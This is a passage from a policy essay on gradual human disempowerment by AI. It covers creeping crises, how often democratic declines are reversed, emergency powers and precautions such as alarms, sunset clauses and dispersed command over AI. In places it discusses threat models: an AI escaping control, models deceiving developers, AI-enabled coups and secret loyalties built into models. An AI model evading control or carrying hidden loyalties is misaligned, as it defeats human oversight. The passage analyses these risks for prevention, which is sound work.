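Researchers who study crises mostly work on sudden ones. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) describe the *creeping crisis*, a threat to a society's values or vital systems that builds up slowly, with occasional warning signs, while the authorities do too little about it. Antibiotic resistance is one of their examples. Attention to the threat develops separately from the threat itself, and can fall while the danger grows. For example, people may stop worrying after a hospital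 contains an outbreak of a resistant infection, even though doctors elsewhere still overprescribe antibiotics.

In some of these cases, a single event drew attention to the problem. American politicians avoided the subject of AIDS for years, until the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had long warned about organized crime, but politicians called for a broad response only after the lawyer Derk Wiersum was murdered in Amsterdam in 2019. Each death was a visible symptom of the slow problem rather than a collapse. Western countries eventually brought AIDS under control, though only after many more people had died. A gradual loss of human influence might produce similar symptoms, such as a scandal over a ministry in which no official could explain a decision, or it might produce none.

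People can also miss a slow change because their idea of normal changes with it. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Daniel Pauly (1995) argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural level, and so measures only the losses since then. He described a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark, where tuna later became rare.

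Baselines can shift within a few years, too. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, analysed more than 2 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about weather with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts, but the effect faded if the county had experienced similar temperatures in recent years. The researchers estimated that people's sense of normal weather was based on the weather two to eight years earlier.

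Extreme temperatures also made the tone of people's posts more negative, and this effect did not fade. People had stopped remarking on the weather but had not got used to it. If the same is true of influence, people could go on minding a loss they no longer talk about. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and weather is easier to perceive than political influence. Temperature is also measured, so scientists can see a trend that the public has stopped mentioning.

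Urgent problems may also draw attention away from slow ones. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI systems designed to hold people's attention would make visible crises seem more important than structural dangers. Institutions would keep moving money and analysts to the latest emergency until nobody was left who could plan for slower problems. In Sahoo's simulations, people irreversibly lose the capacity to contest AI decisions within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if they have formal ways to challenge them.

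Sahoo's figures are theoretical; they depend on the assumptions in the equations and aren't supported by data from real institutions. Hudson's death and the Amsterdam murder also show that a visible event can draw attention to a slow danger when it is a symptom of that danger. Crowding out is more plausible when the emergency, such as a flood, has a different cause from the slow danger.

### How often countries reverse a democratic decline

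The closest thing to a long-term measurement of people's influence over their governments comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Thousands of experts rate countries, and V-Dem combines their ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) used V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index to find every substantial decline in democracy between 1900 and 2022 and identify which ones countries reversed.

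A decline begins in a year when the index falls by at least 0.01, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the index clearly turns upward or stays flat for five years. If a substantial recovery begins within five years of that end, Nord and colleagues treat the decline and recovery as a single episode, which they later named a "U-turn". They chose five years because most countries hold at least one election in that time.

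The share of declines that countries reversed depends on how one treats those still under way at the end of 2022.

| Declines counted | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All finished declines, 1900–2022 | 98 of 204 | 48% |
| The same, plus 40 unfinished ones counted as not reversed | 98 of 244 | 40% |
| Finished declines before the mid-1990s | 66 of 158 | 42% |
| Finished declines since the mid-1990s | 32 of 46 | 70% |
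| The same, plus the 40 unfinished ones counted as not reversed | 32 of 86 | 37% |

The last row assumes that all 40 unfinished declines belong to the recent period. If countries reversed them all, the share would be 84 percent instead of 37. The 70 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because countries that recover quickly enter the finished group sooner than those that keep declining. The version of the study published in 2025 has slightly higher figures, 52 percent overall and 73 percent for the last 30 years, according to the abstract quoted in Jezebel's *Study*.

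In 91 of the 98 recoveries, the country regained roughly its old level of democracy or exceeded it. On average, the index fell by 0.24 over 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 years and then rose by 0.27 over 3.7 years, so countries took about twice as long to regain democracy as to lose it. At their lowest point, 95 percent of these countries were autocracies, so a complete breakdown of democracy did not by itself prevent a return.

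V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, finds that the successful cases tended to have courts that stayed independent, elections that stayed reasonably fair, a united opposition, large protests and help from foreign governments. Parliaments could do very little once a decline had started. Speed seems to have mattered a great deal. On average, countries halted the decline within about four years of its start and began to reverse it within about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that had broken down regained its old level if the decline had lasted more than a decade.

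That could mean that the chance of reversal shrinks as rulers consolidate their power, but the same pattern could appear even if no country's chances changed. Suppose that 50 declining countries have strong courts and a 30 percent chance of reversal each year, and another 50 have weak courts and a 2 percent chance. In the first year, 16 percent of the countries reverse their decline. After ten years, nearly all the countries with strong courts have recovered, so only about 3 percent of the remaining countries reverse their decline the next year. Both explanations may be partly right, but a shrinking chance of reversal would be a much stronger reason to hurry.

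### What the figures leave out

Many of these recoveries followed a shock. Nord and colleagues include Denmark and other countries that Germany occupied in the Second World War, Kuwait after the Iraqi invasion, and coups that soon led to new elections. The recent cases are closer to a slow loss of influence, since elected leaders now often dismantle democracy gradually and by legal means.

A U-turn doesn't have to end in democracy either. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that in 36 of the 68 cases in which a country returned to roughly its old level of democracy, it was undemocratic both before and after. They also found that before 1994, about 82 percent of the countries that did return to democracy held the restored level for at least five years. Since then only Malawi and Mali have done so, and both had stopped being democracies by the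 sixth year.

The five-year limit also leaves out some successes. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and ended in 1983, but this doesn't count as a U-turn because six years separated the decline from the recovery. The share of declines that people eventually reverse is therefore higher than the share they reverse within five years.

Slow enough declines do not appear in the data. If a country's score fell by 0.008 every year, it would lose 0.4 in half a century, far more than the average loss in a U-turn, but no single year's drop would reach the 0.01 that marks the start of a decline. The experts who rate countries for V-Dem might miss the change too. *Global Challenges to Democracy* cites Little and Meng's criticism that these ratings are subjective and that the experts' standards may shift over time. If the experts expect less of a free press as the press becomes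 less free, the index stays level, which is the same problem Pauly described in another field. Stricter standards would instead make the index show a decline that hasn't happened.

### Hungary, where an election stopped a long decline

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years from 2010. *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (Szelényi, 2026) describes a system that combined economic favours for a privileged few, a large propaganda apparatus and a rewritten constitution. There was no coup, and daily life went on. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes Hungary from 2018 onwards as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short of democracy. By 2025 Hungary's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which covers checks on the government as well as elections, had fallen by 0.451, the largest of the 44 declines then under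 way.

Hungary's opposition won by a landslide in April 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister the following month. The country's decline had lasted well over a decade, so a reader of V-Dem's brief would have thought a reversal very unlikely.

Magyar belonged to Orbán's political circle until he broke with it in February 2024. He became famous through an interview on an independent YouTube channel, which pro-government media could not stop people from watching. Most opponents of the government then united behind his party. The stagnating economy probably lost Orbán votes, but there had been no collapse. Officials counted the ballots, and Orbán left office.

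Winning the election did not undo the decline. Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026), considers undoing it harder than winning. According to Szelényi, many loyalists of the old government were still in office in June, including the president, and the European Union was withholding €16 billion over breaches of the rule of law. A deadline at the end of August gave the new government a strong reason to reform quickly.

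By then it had made considerable progress. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) attributes the speed to high public trust and a majority large enough to change the constitution. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, saw energetic reform with occasional stumbles. It is still unclear whether Hungary will count as a full recovery. Tageblatt's *Ungarn ein halbes Jahr nach den Wahlen* (2026) reported that in late November the European Parliament was only drawing up a first assessment.

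Poland shows how much the size of the majority matters. Donald Tusk's coalition defeated the Law and Justice party in 2023, after eight years, but lacked the majority needed to change the constitution. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the president, an ally of the old government, used his veto against the coalition's reforms, and the Constitutional Tribunal, which Law and Justice had packed with loyal judges, also obstructed them. In 2025 Poland's score was still below its 2015 level. If Orbán had made Hungary's constitution impossible to amend, Magyar's landslide would still have changed the government, but the new government would have had no legal way to undo much of what Orbán had done.

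### Sri Lanka, where an election was not enough

Sri Lanka's course resembled Hungary's through its 2015 election. Mahinda Rajapaksa became president in 2005 and over ten years weakened the courts, concentrated power in the presidency and repressed journalists and opponents. In 2015 he lost to Maithripala Sirisena, who had built a broad coalition and promised to limit the president's powers.

But the recovery failed. Bianchi and colleagues explain that Rajapaksa loyalists still filled many of the institutions Sirisena meant to reform, and that his coalition split. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed his own prime minister and appointed Rajapaksa instead. The attempt failed but badly damaged the government, and in 2019 Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency.

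The Rajapaksa family lost power after an economic disaster. In 2022 Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency and defaulted on its debt, and people queued for days for fuel. Large crowds protested, trade unions called general strikes, and ministers resigned en masse. In July a crowd occupied President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's residence, and he fled the country and resigned.

The crisis gave millions of people the same grievance at once, which years of weakened courts had not done. But it did not restore democracy by itself. Parliament first chose a successor backed by the Rajapaksas' party. Voters did not elect an outsider, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, until 2024, and they then gave his party more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. According to the *Democracy Report 2026*, Sri Lanka now has the highest democracy score in its history.

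Nobody can know whether Sri Lankans would have removed the Rajapaksas without the crisis. Gotabaya had to face an election by 2024 anyway, and might have lost it. But voters had already removed the family from power once, and it returned within five years.

### What these reversals depended on

Hungary, Poland and Botswana each show that countries can repair their democracies without a shock. In Botswana, voters in 2024 ended almost six decades of rule by one party after a period of democratic decline. These cases also support Jedlička's complaint that accounts of gradual AI risk include too little about people who fight back.

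In all of these countries, however, the rulers still needed people. Orbán needed voters, as well as officials to run the election. Sri Lanka's government needed workers who could strike and ministers who could resign. Magyar's break with his own side mattered because he was an insider whom others believed, and because he could still speak on an independent channel. AI could end the need for those officials and workers. If government-controlled AI systems chose what most people read, a defector might never find an audience.

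Every ruler in V-Dem's data needed people, so the 48 percent figure for how often people reversed a decline can't be applied to a regime that no longer needs them.

The figures are also more relevant to entrenched rule than to gradual disempowerment, because a democracy index mainly tracks elections, rights and checks on government. A country could keep a very high score while decisions passed to AI systems and its economy stopped depending on its citizens. Voters would also have no single leader responsible for the decline, like Orbán, to vote out.

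Zambia is perhaps the closest parallel. In 2021 its voters replaced an increasingly authoritarian president with Hakainde Hichilema, whom the old government had once jailed. Democracy returned the following year. But Hichilema had inherited a powerful presidency and a struggling economy, and Bianchi and colleagues report that his government then obstructed opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. By 2025 V-Dem again classed Zambia as an autocracy. Replacing the president had not changed the incentives of the office. A government elected to protect human influence from AI would likewise face pressure to use AI, because its rivals would be using it to cut costs or strengthen their armies.

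## Does preparing for shocks help, do nothing or make these failures more likely?

Sri Lanka's economic crisis helped people remove their rulers, but crises elsewhere have helped rulers strengthen their control. Preparing for shocks can also make failures that involve no shock either less or more likely. A village that installs its own solar panels and a government that gives itself the power to censor the press may both be preparing for a war, but only the village makes its people more independent.

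### Preparations that keep a way back open

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend retained expertise, decision rights that people can contest, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives, so that people can still take back authority they have delegated to AI. Disaster planners want some of the same things. A hospital that keeps offline records and staff who can work from them can get through a cyberattack, and it can also drop an AI supplier whose terms it dislikes. Regional governments that can act without the capital can respond when a disaster cuts them off, and they are harder for one captured ministry to control.

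Gruetzemacher describes how preparation could also reduce the harm done by stopping an AI system that has escaped control. A government might have to shut down data centres, networks or even the power supply, which could itself cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher suggests using such measures only when the incident is about as damaging as they would be. Suppose a month without data centres would cost a country $200 billion, but reserves of food, medicine and backup power would reduce the cost to $50 billion. Officials with these reserves could justify a shutdown for an incident a quarter as damaging, and could probably act earlier.

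Gradual disempowerment may never produce an incident that officials can weigh against the disruption a shutdown would cause. Limiting that disruption still matters, because a parliament can't credibly threaten to restrict an AI system if hospitals would have to close the next day. But it helps only while somebody has the authority to order a shutdown and wants to use it.

### Could better recovery leave better values behind?

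Some defenders of resilience work think its main long-term benefit is political. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, thinks resilience matters more for reducing the chance of global totalitarianism and improving the values that end up in AI than for preventing extinction. He made this case in a discussion of MacAskill's (2025) essay *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*

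The argument is that if a nuclear war blocked out sunlight, governments might ban food exports and fight over the remaining food. They would be more likely to cooperate if they knew that doing so could feed everyone. Denkenberger expects people who had not been killing each other over food to have better values, and those people would then shape the institutions and AI systems that came afterwards.

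MacAskill agreed that preventing a nuclear war would have such benefits, because the war would do disproportionate damage to the democracies of North America and Europe. He wanted to see the argument about resilience spelled out. A participant in the discussion of the online essay *Irrecoverable collapse* could imagine a disaster leading to authoritarian rule in some countries but found it hard to see how one could produce a totalitarian world government.

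Evidence from smaller disasters is discouraging. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) compared changes in democracy scores across island countries between 1950 and 2020. It used the timing and strength of storms, which governments can't control, to estimate their effect, and found that storms reduced the scores by about 4 percent in the following year. Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations* links the effect to disaster aid but not to other development aid. Disaster aid comes with few conditions, so politicians can use it to buy support from people who feel vulnerable.

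The island study gives a reason to doubt that relief improves politics by itself, although a storm is far smaller than a nuclear war and aid that arrives afterwards differs from food stored beforehand. The political effect may depend on who hands out the food. Gruetzemacher would similarly judge a recovery inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power.

Even if Denkenberger is right, preparing for shocks helps only by keeping a disaster from leading to bad government, so it wouldn't help if AI produced a lock-in without a disaster.

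### Grain, refuges and rebuilding manuals

Three common preparations would do little against most failures without a shock.

| Measure | Lock-in of values or institutions | Entrenched AI-enabled rule | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food reserve | No direct effect | Can sustain a strike if households hold the food and rulers still need workers | Helps only if people can no longer afford food |
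| Refuge | Could preserve another way of life if it stays out of reach | Could hide a few opponents | Little effect unless residents keep skills that others have lost |
| Rebuilding manual | Could preserve forgotten or forbidden ideas | No direct effect | Could preserve knowledge of work that AI has taken over |

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models how civilizations collapse and recover, using a "recovery fraction" and a "recovery delay". "Recovery kits" of essential knowledge would raise the fraction. Messages that people could still understand centuries later, like those designed for nuclear waste sites, might shorten the delay. Neither measure would weaken a ruler whom AI has entrenched while industry keeps running.

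An archive of how people made decisions without AI might be more useful than one of technical instructions. A country with working steelworks doesn't need instructions for smelting iron, but records of how nurses ran a ward or how a town council argued over its budget could show later generations what people used to decide for themselves. This could counter the shifting baselines that Pauly described in fisheries, where each generation takes the conditions it started with as normal. Readers would still need the power to act on what they learned.

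A researcher commenting on *Irrecoverable collapse* ranked responses to catastrophe from plan A to plan F. Plan A is to prevent it. The later plans are, in order, to contain it, keep civilization going, recover from collapse, survive in refuges and resurrect civilization. Only plan A fits a failure without a shock, because the others all assume that a disaster has begun.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

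Governments also prepare for shocks by writing emergency powers into law. A state of emergency typically allows the executive to bypass parliament and suspend some rights. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 to find out whether states of emergency endanger democracy.

Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes a study that combined V-Dem's expert ratings with two sources of data on declared emergencies. The ratings showed 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After allowing for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, the study found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. In a revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the figure was 75 percent. If a democracy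 normally had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline each year, its chance under a state of emergency would be 3.2 or 3.5 percent by these estimates. When a substantial decline coincided with an emergency, democracy broke down in 86 percent of cases.

The study can't show how much of the democratic decline the emergencies caused. A leader who is already dismantling democracy may declare an emergency as part of the plan, and unrest can cause both an emergency and democratic decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of serious illness and also make it worse.

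Turkey fits both descriptions. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government was already tightening its control over the courts and media before the failed coup of 2016. Under the state of emergency that followed, it jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. Turkey also adopted a presidential constitution during this period, with little public debate, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a five-country study. The emergency ended in 2018, but the new constitution still allowed Erdoğan to govern by decree.

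In Hungary, Orbán's government kept successive emergencies going from 2015, over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and often gained powers unrelated to the crisis. Voters still removed Orbán in 2026, so even a decade of emergencies need not make a ruler permanent. In December 2024, South Koreans stopped a declaration of martial law within a night because the public mobilized in large numbers, parliamentary staff helped and some members of the security forces hesitated. That hesitation would be lost if obedient machines replaced the security forces.

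The type of emergency may matter. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a study of consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, found that democracy declined with emergencies over man-made domestic events but not with those over natural disasters. But IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, reports that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly because of emergency measures. The findings may differ because established democracies cope better, since Peltz also found less abuse of emergency provisions where courts were independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. Many of the AI shocks governments are preparing for, such as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, would be man-made.

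Whether emergency powers are worth the risk depends partly on how many lives they save. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) studied this using data on natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how much power it gave the executive in an emergency, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights or censor the media. Among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died where the executive had more power, with about 16 percent more deaths for each standard deviation increase in the score.

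Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But they found no clear effect of declaring an emergency, so the result may partly reflect other differences between countries. Evidence from COVID-19 also gives little support to the idea of a trade-off. In *Worth the Sacrifice?* (2020), Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues found no relationship between governments' violations of democratic standards and death rates.

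Legal limits can help only if governments obey them. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely to make unlawful declarations.

These studies covered emergencies and emergency powers, not stockpiles of food or medicine. Stockpiles might even make emergency rule less likely, because a government that can feed a flooded region has less excuse to suspend parliament.

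### Who controls the switches?

Preparing for AI incidents can also concentrate power. Gruetzemacher's proposals include emergency controls on computing, the ability to cut a country's network into segments, and robots that stop working unless a human-controlled system regularly renews their authorization. These measures could keep people in charge if an AI system escaped control. But a president who controlled the authorization system could disable a rebellious province's robots while keeping the army's robots running.

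Gruetzemacher would require two people to approve restarting an energy system after an emergency shutdown. This rule protects against one rogue official, but not against a ruler who appoints both approvers.

Sturdy infrastructure can also contribute to what Dornelles and colleagues call undesirable resilience. A backup generator at a data centre may protect patients' records or the AI that the secret police use to track dissidents. If a dictator can keep power stations running through strikes and sanctions, the opposition has less to bargain with. Solar panels on private roofs also make the electricity supply more reliable, but they leave households less dependent on the government.

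### Could a collapse break a lock-in?

If sturdier infrastructure can protect a bad regime, a disaster that destroyed the infrastructure might free people from the regime. Resilience could then prolong a lock-in, and collapse might even seem desirable.

In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) imagined 100 worlds like ours in which 90 percent of people die and technology eventually recovers. Aldred guessed that people would end up with better values than before the collapse in 30 of these worlds, worse values in 50 and similar values in 20. One commenter guessed 55 better and 45 worse, and another expected 1 better and 69 worse. The first commenter also noted that anyone about 70 percent sure of an improvement might reach the "uncomfortable conclusion" that collapse was acceptable or desirable.

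The disagreement was partly about luck. Survivors who remembered some moral progress might do better the second time if today's values are typical of what history produces, but they would probably do worse if people today have been unusually lucky. The guesses are too far apart for anyone to have good grounds for being 70 percent sure.

Aldred was asking about a collapse of today's world. The case for a reset is strongest for people under a permanent and brutal dictatorship, because most alternatives would be an improvement, but it fails even there. The first reason is that, at today's population, Aldred's scenario would kill more than 7 billion people, most of them the people the reset was supposed to free.

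The regime might also survive. An AI regime with backups around the world could recover before its subjects did. Disasters can also strengthen rulers less powerful than that. Bjørnskov and Voigt describe how Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane in the early 1930s to impose martial law and consolidate a long dictatorship in the Dominican Republic.

The fall of the regime would not guarantee a better one either, since countries have seldom become democracies after an autocracy was ended by force. Survivors might not be able to rebuild at all. *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that the population would not necessarily return to its former level, and that people would have to industrialize again without the easily accessible fossil fuels that earlier generations burned.

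Suppose, generously, that a collapse has a 50 percent chance of ending the regime, survivors then have a 70 percent chance of rebuilding, and what they build has a 40 percent chance of being better. The chance that all three happen is 14 percent. A peaceful reversal with only a 0.2 percent chance each year would be as likely to happen within about 75 years. If the regime were permanent, waiting would achieve nothing, but the people living under it could hardly know it was permanent.

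A shock can weaken a ruler without causing a collapse, as happened in Sri Lanka. Food at home and independent communications would help people survive such a crisis and take advantage of it. The chance that a shock might help people escape a regime is a reason to be careful about protecting the regime's means of control, but not a reason to leave its subjects unprepared.

### Dividing effort between shocks and other work

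Preparing for shocks is worthwhile whether or not it helps against lock-in. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the world, and wars and natural pandemics will remain possible. Any effect of preparation on lock-in matters mainly for deciding how much to spend and on what.

In the invented example used earlier, 4 percentage points of existential risk came from failures with a collapse and 6 from failures without one. A programme that halved the risk from collapse would remove 2 points. If it also made failures without a collapse a third more likely, it would add 2 points and cancel the benefit. If it made them a tenth less likely, it would cut the total by 2.6 points. With 9 points from collapse and 1 from other failures, the same programme would remove 4.5 points, and even doubling the other risk would add only 1. The more of the risk that comes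 from failures without a collapse, the more carefully planners need to check whether a programme makes those failures more likely.

MacAskill gives a reason to spend more on improving the future humanity would have if it survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but the future would then be only 10 percent as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would raise the future's expected value from 8 to 10 percent of the best possible. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival unchanged, would raise it from 8 to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large.

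This calculation compares the size of the problems, not what a given budget could achieve. It also doesn't separate shocks from other failures, because MacAskill counts takeover by a valueless AI as a failure to survive. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill gives work on survival and work on improving the future only broadly similar priority, because it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve the future. The essay lists reducing the risk that a few people concentrate power as one of the more promising areas.

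Preparations that also preserve people's independence, such as local supplies, offline records and practice without AI, are a sensible place to start because they could help whether or not a failure begins with a shock. Funders should judge vaccines and central grain reserves by the lives they would save in a disaster, without extra credit for preventing lock-in. Emergency powers and central shutdown systems need a stricter test, since the people who control them could use them to stay in power. Work against entrenched rule and gradual disempowerment needs its own budget, because a country with full granaries and excellent shelters may have done nothing to reduce those risks.

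## Which precautions work when there is nothing to rebuild?

Few measures for preventing entrenched rule or gradual disempowerment have been tested. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), Forethought lists ways to improve the long-term future but expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful.

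A disaster makes it clear when to act and leads people to reconsider how they do things. Without one, they have to decide in advance what will prompt them to act and when they will reconsider.

### Alarms that don't wait for a disaster

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. For the economy, they would track AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends unsupervised. For culture, they would measure how much widely read or watched material people still create. For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and the complexity of legislation, since people may struggle to understand very complex laws.

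They leave the thresholds for these indicators to future research. An indicator works as an alarm only if somebody has decided beforehand which level should trigger which response. For example, labour's share of US output has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, so Congress could decide now that a fall to 50 percent would trigger a public inquiry. Fixing the number in advance stops later officials from treating each new low as normal.

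Economic policy already uses such triggers. When British inflation is more than 1 percentage point above or below its 2 percent target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter explaining why. A trigger is weak, though, if the people who breach the threshold can suspend the response. The European Union limits its members' budget deficits to 3 percent of output, but when France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers suspended the procedure against them in 2003.

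The main objection to these indicators is that AI's share of decisions is poor evidence of who is in control. It would be better to test whether people can still catch and correct mistakes. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording how many the screeners spot. An auditor could likewise insert wrong decisions into the cases that officials review. This would test only the officials' ability to spot mistakes, so a government would still need other indicators of whether anyone acts on what they find.

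### What incident-reporting laws would miss

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires AI developers to report incidents within 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to report within 72 hours. According to the Senate, the Act's reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It can be any of the following:

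- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident." The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

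A slow loss of human influence might not meet any of these conditions. It might injure nobody and destroy no property, and the AI might obey its users and deceive no one. A bloodless coup could also fall outside the definitions if the AI did exactly what the plotters told it. Both laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Under New York's law, a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

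The gap exists because these laws were written for sudden dangers. It would be hard to close by adding a fifth kind of incident, because the duty to report falls on developers, while most of the evidence of erosion is in the ministries, courts and companies that use their models. Those users would need a duty to publish indicators regularly, whether or not anything had gone wrong. New York's law offers a small opening, because from 2028 the office that runs it must publish an annual report, which can recommend amendments.

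### Powers that expire

Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorize them. If AI speeds up events, the period could be measured in computation instead of years. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument when he wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years."

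With a sunset clause, the supporters of a law must win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win a vote to repeal it. Suppose one chamber of a parliament wants to keep an AI system in government and the other wants to remove it. If both chambers must approve any new law, the system stays under a permanent law but goes when a law with a sunset clause expires.

Forethought cites the satellite organization Intelsat as a successful example of interim agreements. Countries founded it on temporary terms, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later.

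Expiry dates have a mixed record elsewhere. The US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it. Congress had also set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Turkey's parliament extended the 2016 state of emergency seven times, by three months each time. These cases don't establish how often renewal is routine, but they suggest that an expiry date does little when the government controls the vote or says the power is needed for security.

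Lawmakers could make routine renewal harder by requiring a separate recorded vote after an independent review. They also have to make sure the ministry using the AI could manage without it, because otherwise almost any parliament would renew the mandate.

Some decisions can't be undone, so it makes little sense to give them an expiry date. Forethought would delay large-scale claims to resources in space, for instance with restrictions that begin once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Suppose a permanent grant of property rights to AI systems has a 70 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 30 percent chance of doing harm of 30. Making the grant now has an expected value of −2. If waiting ten years did harm of 1 but revealed which outcome to expect, people could make the grant only if it would be beneficial, and the expected value would be 6. If people would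 learn nothing in those ten years, waiting would have no such benefit.

### Keeping people who can do the work and refuse it

Expiry dates and alarms depend on people who can take over from the AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues, partly to subsidize human participation in key sectors.

Assigning people to supervise an AI can achieve very little. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of routes to lock-in and measures against them, cites evidence from Mosier and Manzey (2019) that people supervising automated systems tend to defer to them. Planting errors for supervisors to catch would show when they were deferring, and working regularly without the AI would help them judge its answers. But Park and colleagues' simulation suggests that a little practice may not be enough.

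An institution can bring back a skill if somebody else has kept it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after a break of about a decade, because officers worried about losing satellite navigation. Merchant officers had kept learning to navigate by the stars in the meantime.

People also need to be able to refuse to take part. A soldier who could do a drone's job has no influence over a government that will always use drones instead. Preserving that influence means requiring human consent for certain actions, such as using force against a crowd, and protecting people who refuse to give it. SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report concerns, but only if those concerns involve a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law itself. An engineer who warned that a model was making voters irrelevant would probably have to rely on other laws.

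Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by getting round it. They also want to strengthen human influence, for example with faster and more representative democratic processes and with AI delegates that argue for people's interests. *Here Are The Pathways* offers a little evidence that this could work. It describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a language model to mediate discussions of divisive political issues. The groups reached wider agreement and were less divided afterwards. Mediation of this kind is useful for deciding what people want, but it doesn't give anyone the power to insist on it.

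### Dispersing command over AI

To prevent AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that several branches of government oversee it, and that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Security should be tight enough to restrict even what a company's senior executives can do. Auditors could test models for secret loyalties before deployment, though such a loyalty may affect a model's behavior only in particular circumstances.

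Splitting an army's AI among several suppliers reduces some risks and increases others. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of building in a secret loyalty, independently of the others. If one supplier provides all the AI, there is a 5 percent chance that somebody secretly commands all of it. If three suppliers each provide a third, the chance that at least two are compromised is only 0.7 percent, but the chance that at least one is rises to 14 percent. Dispersal therefore protects against a coup that needs most of the army, but increases the risk of one that needs only a third. If all three suppliers build on the same underlying model, dispersal may give no protection at all.

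Dispersal can conflict with regulation too. A state strong enough to discipline AI companies can also use that power against its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one part of society to correct another can just move the problem from one to the other. For instance, a government that regulates culture to protect people from AI propaganda gains more control over what they see.

Forethought thinks the supply of computer chips already helps balance power between countries. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all make essential or nearly essential contributions to it, which would give them bargaining power during a rapid advance in AI. Forethought also favours a multilateral project to build the most advanced AI. Such a project could itself become the single centre of power that dispersal is meant to prevent, so its members would have to keep power balanced among themselves.

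### The proposed Manchester Compact

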